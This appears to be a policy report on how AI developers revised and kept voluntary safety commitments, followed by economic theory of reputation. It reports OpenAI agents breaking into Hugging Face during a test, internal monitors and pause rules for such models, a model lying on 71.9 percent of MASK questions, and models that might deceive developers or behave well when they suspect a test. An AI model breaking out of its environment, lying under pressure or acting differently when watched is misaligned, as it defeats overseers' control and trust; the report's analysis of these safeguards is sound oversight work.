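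OpenAI also promised in 2023 to test versions of a model that it had trained further for a particular misuse. In version 2, it makes this testing depend on the access users will have, and gives releasing a model's weights as an example of when to do it. Someone who stole the weights could also train them further, so the change relies on good security.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is stricter about models that might cause harm on their own, a subject the 2023 text covered in one sentence. A model that reaches the High capability level for cyberattacks needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company, even if OpenAI never releases it. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised this addition and found the new text clearer overall, but still called it "totally inadequate". Its main complaint was that OpenAI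 hardly specified how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the text did not commit the company to much.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI claimed "stronger requirements" for what it means to minimise a risk sufficiently. The requirements are more detailed, with long lists of possible safeguards and ways to test them. But OpenAI called those lists illustrative, and it has to adopt a listed safeguard only if it selects it. OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them.

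### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI brought a form of persuasion back into its commitments in May 2026 because of the law. It had judged this danger to be outside its Preparedness Framework, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI (2026) published the new document to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

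On 18 August, OpenAI announced a larger change to its safety rules. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, and preliminary evidence suggested that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the change a rewrite, while OpenAI used the word "evolve".

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes rules that the company had already adopted. Code written by a model must run in stronger isolation, and riskier work has less access to the internet. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security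 boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. For models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, the monitoring covers all tests and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools. For Astra, it covers every use with tools.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a fifth of the machine, which overstates the share because OpenAI has plenty of computing power that the system does not monitor. The monitoring still requires a large, continuing use of computing power and makes OpenAI's safety practices stricter, but it came late. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been running it on the model that broke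 out, because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI also published the new rules in a post rather than in the framework. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, but OpenAI made no similar promise about changes to the August rules.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denied. The 2023 framework had given that team most of the practical work. Version 2 does not name the team, so disbanding it would not in itself have violated that version.

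OpenAI formally placed Astra at Critical on 1 September. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. Version 2 of the framework had also left the standard for Critical safeguards to be written later, as Anthropic had done with its level 4.

Four weeks later the new framework was still unfinished. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that operators make in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star", which is a goal rather than a promise. The company was "working on a framework" to turn such practices into rules.

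OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no new framework among its posts between 7 October and 9 November. On 18 November, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research to public release. Version 2 was apparently still in force three months after the announcement.

OpenAI then proposed rules for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a set threshold. For the first threshold, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI argued that shared standards would let companies continue without putting the more careful ones at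 a disadvantage, but it did not specify who would enforce them.

The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, along with other tests. Perplexity is a weak basis for a rule that outsiders are supposed to check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. The proposal resembles the industry column in Anthropic's version 3.0, but so far OpenAI has added it to its own duties without replacing them.

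### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its Frontier Safety Framework. The first version, published in May 2024, set thresholds for autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research. Version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, recommended a level of security for each threshold and added a plan for models that might deliberately deceive their developers. The company also wrote that whether it adopted the safeguards might depend on what other developers did.

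The same version dropped the autonomy threshold, which concerned a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself. Anthropic had reduced the duties attached to this ability in October 2024, and OpenAI did so in April 2025. The texts are consistent with two explanations: all three companies may have read the evidence in the same way, and each may also have found it easier to drop a rule that a rival had already dropped.

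In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its own. It said this built on its research into how AI systems can manipulate people. The two companies were considering similar models but reached opposite conclusions about whether the danger belonged in a safety framework. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

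Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes the framework listed and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" narrows the promise, which doesn't apply if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. In April 2026, when it released its Muse Spark model, Meta replaced the framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which also covers loss of control.

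xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in February 2025 that applied only to future models. The finished version of August 2025 contains numerical limits. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological weapons, and should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Numbers make a promise easier to check, but these are uneven. A model could lie in 49 percent of the test cases and still meet xAI's limit, which is supposed to guard against loss of control.

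### Two promises outside the frameworks

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team to lead research on aligning systems much smarter than people, that is, making them behave as people intend. It pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. The pledge didn't cover computing power secured later, so the pledged amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI grew. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, it had pledged 20, or an average of 5 a year. Once it was using 500 units a year, those 5 would be 1 percent of its annual use.

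OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its research groups. It did not announce any change to the pledge, so this was not a revision, and the deadline was still three years away. OpenAI could have kept its word through other teams, but outsiders cannot tell because there is no published account of the spending.

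Google's pledge on weapons was simpler, with no thresholds or later steps. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, the same day that Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its framework.

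Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, attributed the change to global competition over AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. Under the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch replied that the change showed why voluntary principles cannot replace law. Hassabis and Manyika gave a reason for Google to work with democratic governments on defence, but they did not explain why it kept no narrower ban, for example on weapons that choose human targets by themselves.

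### Direction and timing

| Company | Commitment | Date | What changed | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Computing pledge | May 2024 | Disbanded the team meant to lead the work | Spread the work across research groups | Looser in practice |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Feb 2025 | Added security levels and deceptive models, dropped self-replication | Better understanding of the risks | Mixed |
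| Google | Weapons pledge | Feb 2025 | Removed the ban | Global competition, national security | Looser |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Removed persuasion | Outside its definition of severe harm | Looser |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Made outside checks optional, ended yearly drills | For drills, continuous testing is more durable | Looser |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Raised the Critical bar for AI research | No specific reason | Looser |
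| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Lowered the Critical bar for cyberattacks | No specific reason | Tighter |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Required safeguards against misbehaving models in some internal use | Models would soon be able to cause severe harm | Tighter |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Aug 2025 | Added numerical limits, covered current models | Completion of the draft | Tighter |
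| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Sept 2025 | Added manipulation and more internal reviews | New research on the risks | Tighter |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | April 2026 | Added loss of control | More capable models | Tighter |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Added manipulation and loss of control | New legal requirements | Tighter |
| OpenAI | Rules outside its frameworks | Aug 2026 | Required monitoring and stronger isolation | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra | Tighter |

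Seven of the thirteen changes tightened a commitment and five loosened one, but these counts are of little use alone. One document can fill one row or six, depending on how it is divided, and adding a risk category with few duties attached matters less than ending a ban. Most of the changes that loosened a commitment removed a whole subject, a check by outsiders or a limit on what the company could sell. Those that tightened one mostly added dangers to study or safeguards to build, which a developer can do while it continues to release models.

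Four of the five changes that loosened commitments were made between February and April 2025. OpenAI wrote at the time that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would be. It therefore rewrote its duties shortly before they were likely to impose any burden. The timing is consistent with having just learned what the next models would require, or with wanting to avoid that burden. The later changes tightened commitments, and OpenAI attributed one of them to a law and another to a break-in. Anthropic does not fit this sequence, since it gave up its duty to pause in February 2026.

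These cases are also not independent. OpenAI credited Meta's framework for some of its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and Anthropic's policy for the idea of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. If one company copies another, two similar changes may reflect only one decision. The companies also wrote their own explanations for the changes, and no comparable developer kept its 2023 text unchanged while facing the same competition, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much of the loosening was due to competition.

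## How well have developers kept their commitments?

Revisions are easy to document because developers publish them. It is harder to tell whether a developer did what its commitments required, because most of the relevant conduct happens inside the company, which decides how much to reveal.

### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the broadest attempt to check, scoring all sixteen companies that accepted the 2023 White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September, and Apple in July 2024. The study used 30 indicators that reuse the wording of the commitments. A company got one point for each indicator if it had published enough evidence that it kept that part, and zero otherwise. Only material the companies had published by the end of 2024 counted. Two researchers separately made all 480 decisions and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole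 team settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83.3 percent), ahead of Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with four points (13.3 percent).

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. The scores support this. Six of the first seven signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they have the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, signed just as early but scored 36.7 percent. Some of the September companies mostly don't develop their own models, so a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for them.

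| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 84% among the eight companies that make such models |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All sixteen report capabilities, but only five report safety evaluations |
| Study risks to society | 55% | Two companies showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Two companies share non-public information with the government |
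| Attack their own models to find dangers | 35% | Two companies cover every risk on the White House's list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The score at the top of the table is too high because many companies got full marks for labelling when they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to label.

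The lowest average score is for weight protection. Wang and colleagues give it as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results, because they score Palantir at zero in one place and at full marks in another, but it is the lowest either way. Publishing security details also helps thieves, so some companies that scored zero may protect their weights well and say nothing. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had published evidence for every part of the commitment, so the others could have published more.

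The companies' record on public reporting is harder to excuse. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which helps to sell them, but eleven published no safety evaluations that met the standard. This was the only commitment that explicitly required publication, so missing documents are direct evidence that a company fell short.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company had to publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025, when the French summit opened. According to an early 2025 copy of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of the original sixteen signatories had done so, counting xAI's draft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing.

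Four companies had joined the commitments after the summit. One of them, Magic, had also published a framework, which brought the total to eleven of twenty. Nvidia became the twelfth by March, according to METR, and the count then stopped rising. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, the number of original signatories with a framework was still ten, and METR still listed six signatories with no framework and two, IBM and Samsung, with partial documents.

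Companies that published on time did not always publish everything they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks AI companies, graded the documents against each component of the Seoul commitments and found that ten of the sixteen signatories had missed at least one. Meta was among them, although it had published its framework a week before the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project found every company's risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

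The deadline carried no penalty, but it led most of the companies, including nearly all the leading US developers, to publish a framework. Once it had passed, it had little effect on the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before or around the time of the Seoul summit and might have maintained them anyway. The deadline's effect is clearer at companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere, which had no framework before the summit.

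### What the outside ratings measure

Two newer ratings cover more ground, but neither directly measures whether companies keep their word.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers graded companies on safety in six areas. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic got the highest overall grade and led in five areas. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got failing grades, and Mistral came last.

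These grades reflect how much a company does, whether or not it promised to. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so it can fail the index without having broken them. A company can also do everything it promised and still get a poor grade. In the previous edition, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave no company higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Few companies had promised plans as detailed as the reviewers wanted.

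The other rating, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scores the texts of twelve published frameworks. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of them on every point would score 54 percent, three times the median of about 18 percent. According to the report, the wording is often too vague for a reader to determine whether a company has kept its commitments.

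### xAI's limit on lying

The clearest breach on record involves one of the few commitments with a numerical limit. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, made deployment conditional on a model lying less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the model the same question without the role. If the model says yes to the tourist and no to the tester, it has lied. The score is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and openly contradicts it.

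Six days later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied on 71.9 percent of the questions. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported the figure but did not mention the limit. xAI wrote that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also considered the model low-risk overall because the model was worse than Grok 4 at tasks that could help someone build weapons or attack computers.

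This defence has some force as an argument about danger, but the limit had no exception for coding models or weak ones. xAI also weakened the defence in the same document by saying it had run its usual tests because customers could use the model for general chat. xAI might point to the start of the framework, which describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". But if that phrase applies to the limit, the limit never required anything. The more natural reading is that xAI broke its rule within a week of publishing it.

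Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, drew attention to the release. He told The Information, for its article *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". The second charge is only partly fair, because the figure was in a public document, where anyone who knew the limit could compare the two.

The breach probably caused little harm, because the limit offered little protection. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch argued that MASK measures how readily a model lies when its instructions pressure it to. That has little to do with whether a model secretly pursues its own goals, and a model that did could behave well whenever it suspected a test. The limit is also looser than it sounds, because evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model could pass without giving one honest answer. The breach is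 therefore better evidence of how seriously xAI took its own framework than of any danger from the model.

xAI did better for a while afterwards. It kept the limit in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version of December 2025. Its Grok 4.1 Thinking model passed with a rate of 49 percent, according to the Midas Project's Brittney Gallagher. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, the company reported 27 percent, down from 43 percent for Grok 4. That is a real improvement if the two figures are comparable, but xAI had used a "modified version" of the test without explaining what it had changed. It also released Grok 4.20 in a mode in which several copies of the model work together, and reported no MASK score for that mode because the test interfered with the copies' instructions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether that mode met the limit.

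xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, replaces the numerical limit with a promise to go ahead with a model only if xAI determines that the risks are "acceptable". The sections on loss of control and on accepting risk contain no figure. A reader could compare 71.9 percent with the old limit and see a breach, but under the new wording xAI could release the same model and say that it had judged the risk acceptable.

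### Disputes over wording at Google and OpenAI

The accusations against Google and OpenAI depend more on what their texts mean.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had agreed in the White House commitments to publish such a report for every significant new model it released to the public. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a first card about three weeks after the release, and critics said it lacked detail. In an open letter that August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

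The White House text sets no deadline for the reports, so Google did not clearly miss one. But within days of the release, Google had offered the model to all Gemini app users, which made it public in the ordinary sense, whatever Google called it. A report published weeks later also comes too late for anyone deciding whether to rely on the model in the meantime. xAI's delay was longer. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a public safety report, although it had promised at Seoul to be open about its risk assessments, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. Its first model card followed in August.

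A similar dispute arose the next year. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", and the Midas Project asked where they were. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further evaluations and that these showed the update was safe to launch.

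If Google ran the evaluations in time, it may have kept its promise, because the passage Gallagher quotes requires it to run them, not to publish them. Google's first answer is still hard to defend. The rule concerns what an updated system can do, and a system that more than doubles its score on a reasoning test may also have gained dangerous abilities, even if the underlying model is the same. Gallagher also suspects that the model was different, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card a week later. Her guess is plausible, but she doesn't prove it.

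In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cyberattacks. Its Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour at that level. OpenAI admitted in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz examined the text and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

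OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the problem. But in its reading, the duty begins only when it detects an ability that it said it had no robust way to measure, so the duty may never begin. This is reinterpretation, as defined earlier, because OpenAI did not change the wording before the release.

In all these disputes, the company decided what its own promise meant while it had a product waiting to be released. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Outsiders cannot confirm this from public documents, which would look the same whether pressure had distorted a judgement or it was an honest close call.

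### When a good score means little

A rating that relies on what companies disclose can miss a breach. In November 2025, three months after xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a Future of Life Institute table on the Seoul commitments listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's own survey answer. That was a better result than the table gave OpenAI, whose framework it listed as still in progress, or Google DeepMind and Meta, where it called the extent of implementation unclear.

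Vague promises are a further problem because almost any conduct satisfies them. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Meta had promised only to "protect children", so they had little basis for withholding the point. A count of broken promises would therefore tend to favour companies that promised nothing specific, and xAI would have scored worse in 2025 for including a number that others left out.

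Even an accurate record of compliance would not show whether the promises changed what companies did, since a company may have promised only what it already planned to do. To find out, a researcher needs a measure of conduct that is independent of the promise, and a group of similar companies that promised nothing. Andrew King and Michael Lenox had both when they studied the US chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

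After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies feared strict new laws. At the end of the 1980s, the main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme with codes of conduct on pollution, safety and openness with neighbours, and required every member to take part. The many chemical companies outside the association served as the comparison group.

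US law required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, whether or not their owners had joined the programme. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 to check whether members cleaned up faster than other companies after the programme began. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's total with the total expected for a factory of its size and industry.

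King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care sped up its members' progress, and found signs that members were improving more slowly than non-members. Members also tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with. King and Lenox concluded that, without explicit sanctions, the programme attracted companies that wanted its good reputation and let them benefit from it without improving.

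The study has limits. Companies chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture. The programme also covered matters other than toxic releases, such as worker safety. AI also differs from the chemical industry. Outsiders can watch a handful of leading AI developers more closely than many hundreds of chemical companies, but the harms that staged commitments address are rare and severe, so there is no yearly total to compare, as there is for toxic releases.

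Still, the finding is a reason to read the AI scores cautiously. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 percent in the ratings by Wang and colleagues, and the other companies averaged 40.7 percent. A similar rating of chemical companies in the 1990s, based on their published environmental policies, might well also have put members of Responsible Care ahead, because the programme gave them codes to publish. The emissions reports did not show members ahead, and AI developers file no equivalent reports.

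## When does reputation make a promise worth keeping?

King and Lenox concluded that Responsible Care failed because it lacked explicit sanctions. Most voluntary commitments by AI developers lack them too, so a developer that keeps an inconvenient commitment must expect to lose something else by breaking it, usually the trust of governments, staff or customers. Economists have studied when that kind of loss is enough to make a promise worth keeping, mostly using shops, monopolists and central banks as examples.

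### How large the loss has to be

Suppose a company can make a one-time gain of g by breaking a promise that no court enforces. Others notice with probability p. If they do, the company loses L in every later period, perhaps because customers pay less or regulators stop accepting its assurances. Otherwise it loses nothing.

Later losses count for less than immediate ones. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that says what a benefit one period from now is worth today. A loss of L next period is worth d × L today, the same loss a period later is worth d × d × L, and the endless series adds up to L × d/(1 − d). Others notice only with probability p, so the company keeps its word when

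g ≤ p × L × d/(1 − d).

With L = 10 and d = 0.9, a company loses 90 in today's terms if others notice its breach. If they notice half of all breaches, the expected loss is 45, so the company would turn down a gain of 40 but not one of 60. The table gives the largest gain the company would turn down, with L = 10 throughout.

| Discount factor | Others notice 25% of breaches | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
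| 0.8 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 95 | 190 |

Small changes in the discount factor matter a great deal. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, splits this factor into how much a company values the future and how likely it is to survive until then. If a unit next period is worth 0.95 today and the company has a 95 percent chance of surviving, the discount factor is about 0.9. If the chance of surviving falls to 80 percent, the discount factor falls to 0.76 and the bound drops from 45 to about 16, even though the managers are as patient as before.

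The formula assumes that the gain comes as a single sum, so anyone applying it to a lasting gain must first convert that gain to its present value. It also assumes that others notice a breach either immediately or not at all, never forgive one they notice, and never mistake a kept promise for a broken one, and that the company cares only about the expected total. The company may break the promise again if nobody noticed the first time, but this does not change the bound, because an unnoticed breach leaves the company facing the same choice as before.

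The most doubtful assumption is that observers trusted the company in the first place. If they expect it to cheat, it has no trust to lose, so it cheats. That outcome is as stable as the one in which it keeps its promise. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (Li and Pei, 2021) notes that when everyone knows a patient player is out for its own gain, the theory allows it to end up with almost any result between the worst and the best. The formula therefore gives the conditions under which a promise can hold, but doesn't show that it will.

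### When observers do not know whom they face

A second account starts from other people's doubt about the promiser's character. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, developed it to solve a puzzle about a chain store with branches in many towns. A local rival in each town, one town after another, decides whether to open a shop. The chain store has threatened a price war against anyone who does.

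Suppose the store earns 2 in a town where the rival stays out, 0 where it lets the rival in, and −1 where it fights a price war. The rival gets 0 for staying out, ½ if it enters unopposed and −½ if the store fights. In the last town the store has no later rival to deter, so it lets the rival in. The rival in the second-to-last town knows this, and so knows that a price war there would deter nobody, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the store never fights, however many towns there are.

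Kreps and Wilson added a small doubt by assuming that each rival thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the owner enjoys price wars and will always fight. A rival enters only if it thinks the chance of a war is at most one half. If it enters and the store fights, later rivals have seen something they thought was at most half likely, but that a belligerent owner would certainly have done. By Bayes' rule, their estimate of the chance that the owner is belligerent must at least double. Nine doublings would take that estimate from one in a thousand to just over one half, and a tenth would take it past certainty. So at most ten rivals can ever have a reason to enter, even if there are a thousand towns.

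These are the last ten towns. While more than ten remain, an ordinary owner would fight any rival, because one concession would reveal that the owner is ordinary and bring in all the later rivals. The rivals foresee this and stay out, so the store keeps its reputation without fighting. A companion article, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), similarly concludes that a price war that loses money in one market can be profitable if it deters entry into others.

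Near the end, the ordinary owner starts to use up its reputation. Suppose rivals put the chance of a belligerent owner at one in ten. All of them stay out until three towns remain, and then one enters. By Kreps and Wilson's formula, an ordinary owner now fights only one time in three. If it fights, the rivals' estimate rises from 10 to 25 percent and the next rival may stay out. If it gives in, every remaining rival enters.

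Patience matters in this account too. Kreps and Wilson found that an ordinary owner gives in to the first rival if its discount factor is below a certain level, which is one third in this example. The basic condition gives the same figure when fighting lowers the owner's payoff by 1 now, giving in lowers it by 2 in every later period, and everyone sees what happened. Doubt about the owner's character explains why observers react so strongly to a single lapse, and why a promise can hold for a long time even if everyone knows the game will end. Even with that doubt, an ordinary owner keeps its promise only if the later payoffs it protects are worth more to it than what it gives up now.

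Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that the idea does not depend on price wars. Their result covers any long-lived party that deals with a series of short-lived ones, each of which can see everything the long-lived party has done. Suppose the short-lived parties think there is some chance, however small, that it is the kind that always acts in the way it would most like to commit to. If it is patient enough, it can count on doing nearly as well as if it were bound to act that way, because it can imitate that kind until they believe it. It must be patient because imitation takes time. If it takes twenty periods to win people over, a party with a discount factor of 0.9 puts only 12 percent of the total weight on everything that comes afterwards, while one with 0.99 puts 82 percent. The chance must also be more than zero,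 because good conduct cannot persuade someone who is certain that such parties don't exist.

Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee covers what the long-lived party earns, not how it behaves. Li and Pei worked out how often a patient party must keep its promise, and found that the share can be surprisingly low. Suppose a firm earns 1 in a period when it sells good quality to trusting customers, 2 when it sells them bad quality, and nothing when they don't trust it. Customers trust it whenever good quality is at least as likely as bad. The firm could then sell trusting customers good quality a third of the time and bad quality another third, and offer bad quality to distrustful customers the rest of the time. It would average 1, the same as if it never cheated. Li and Pei's bound allows this pattern as well as one where the firm always keeps its word, so a valuable reputation doesn't prove good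 conduct.

### Noise and missing records

In these stories observers see what the promiser did. Often they see only results, and good conduct sometimes has bad ones.

Noise lowers the bound even in the simple condition. Suppose observers still notice half of all breaches, but in 10 percent of periods they also wrongly conclude that the company has cheated. The bound falls from 45 to about 19. Cheating then raises the chance of losing their trust by only 40 percentage points, and that trust is worth less because the company will probably lose it one day even if it never cheats.

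Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied reputations that depend on observers' doubt about a party's character. They proved that if observers see only noisy signals of its conduct, the party cannot indefinitely keep up a false reputation for acting against its own immediate interest.

Suppose observers get a good or a bad report on a company each period. The report is good 90 percent of the time after a kept promise and 60 percent of the time after a broken one. Observers start out 99.9 percent sure that the company always keeps its word, and they think an opportunist would break it every time. After one bad report they are still 99.6 percent sure, because the report is much more likely to be bad luck than a sign of an opportunist. A company this trusted can therefore break a promise once with almost no damage to its reputation.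 But if it breaks its promise every period, observers will typically be only about 50 percent sure of it after about 22 periods.

When observers see conduct imperfectly, an opportunist that cheats a little cannot stop in time to keep its reputation. Cripps and colleagues explain why in the simplest case. If observers expected even an opportunist to keep its word from then on, they would learn nothing about its character from a bad report and would not react to it. The opportunist would then have no reason to keep its word. So it keeps cheating now and then, and observers eventually learn from the reports that it is an opportunist. But if observers can see conduct perfectly, one lapse exposes the opportunist, and fear of exposure can make it keep its word indefinitely.

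The proof concerns the very long run and, as Li and Pei note, does not show how fast the reputation wears away. A patient party can still profit from its good name for a long time before that happens. Cripps and colleagues also suggest that reputations could last if something kept renewing observers' uncertainty about the party's character. A change of management might do so, since observers would then have to judge the party afresh.

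Records can also mislead because the promiser edits them. Pei studied a firm that can erase a bad review, for instance by paying off the customer or threatening to sue, for less than it would have cost to provide good quality. He cites research finding that 99.3 percent of eBay reviews were positive although many buyers were dissatisfied. In his model, honest firms never erase reviews, and customers see the remaining reviews but not how many are missing or how old the firm is.

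An opportunist that can erase bad reviews can cheat and be no worse off than before. It will supply good quality only if each new good review raises trust a lot, so full trust must come after fairly few of them. But if firms live long, most honest ones have long records, so a short record looks suspicious and trust has to grow slowly. Because these requirements conflict, some opportunists in the model give up and let a bad review stand, which exposes them. They would do so only if imitating an honest firm were worth hardly more to them than exposure. Pei concludes that even a few opportunists can wipe out nearly all the return from a good reputation, for a firm with a long enough expected life. A better chance of surviving makes a promise easier to keep in the basic condition, but in this model it lowers the return from a good reputation.

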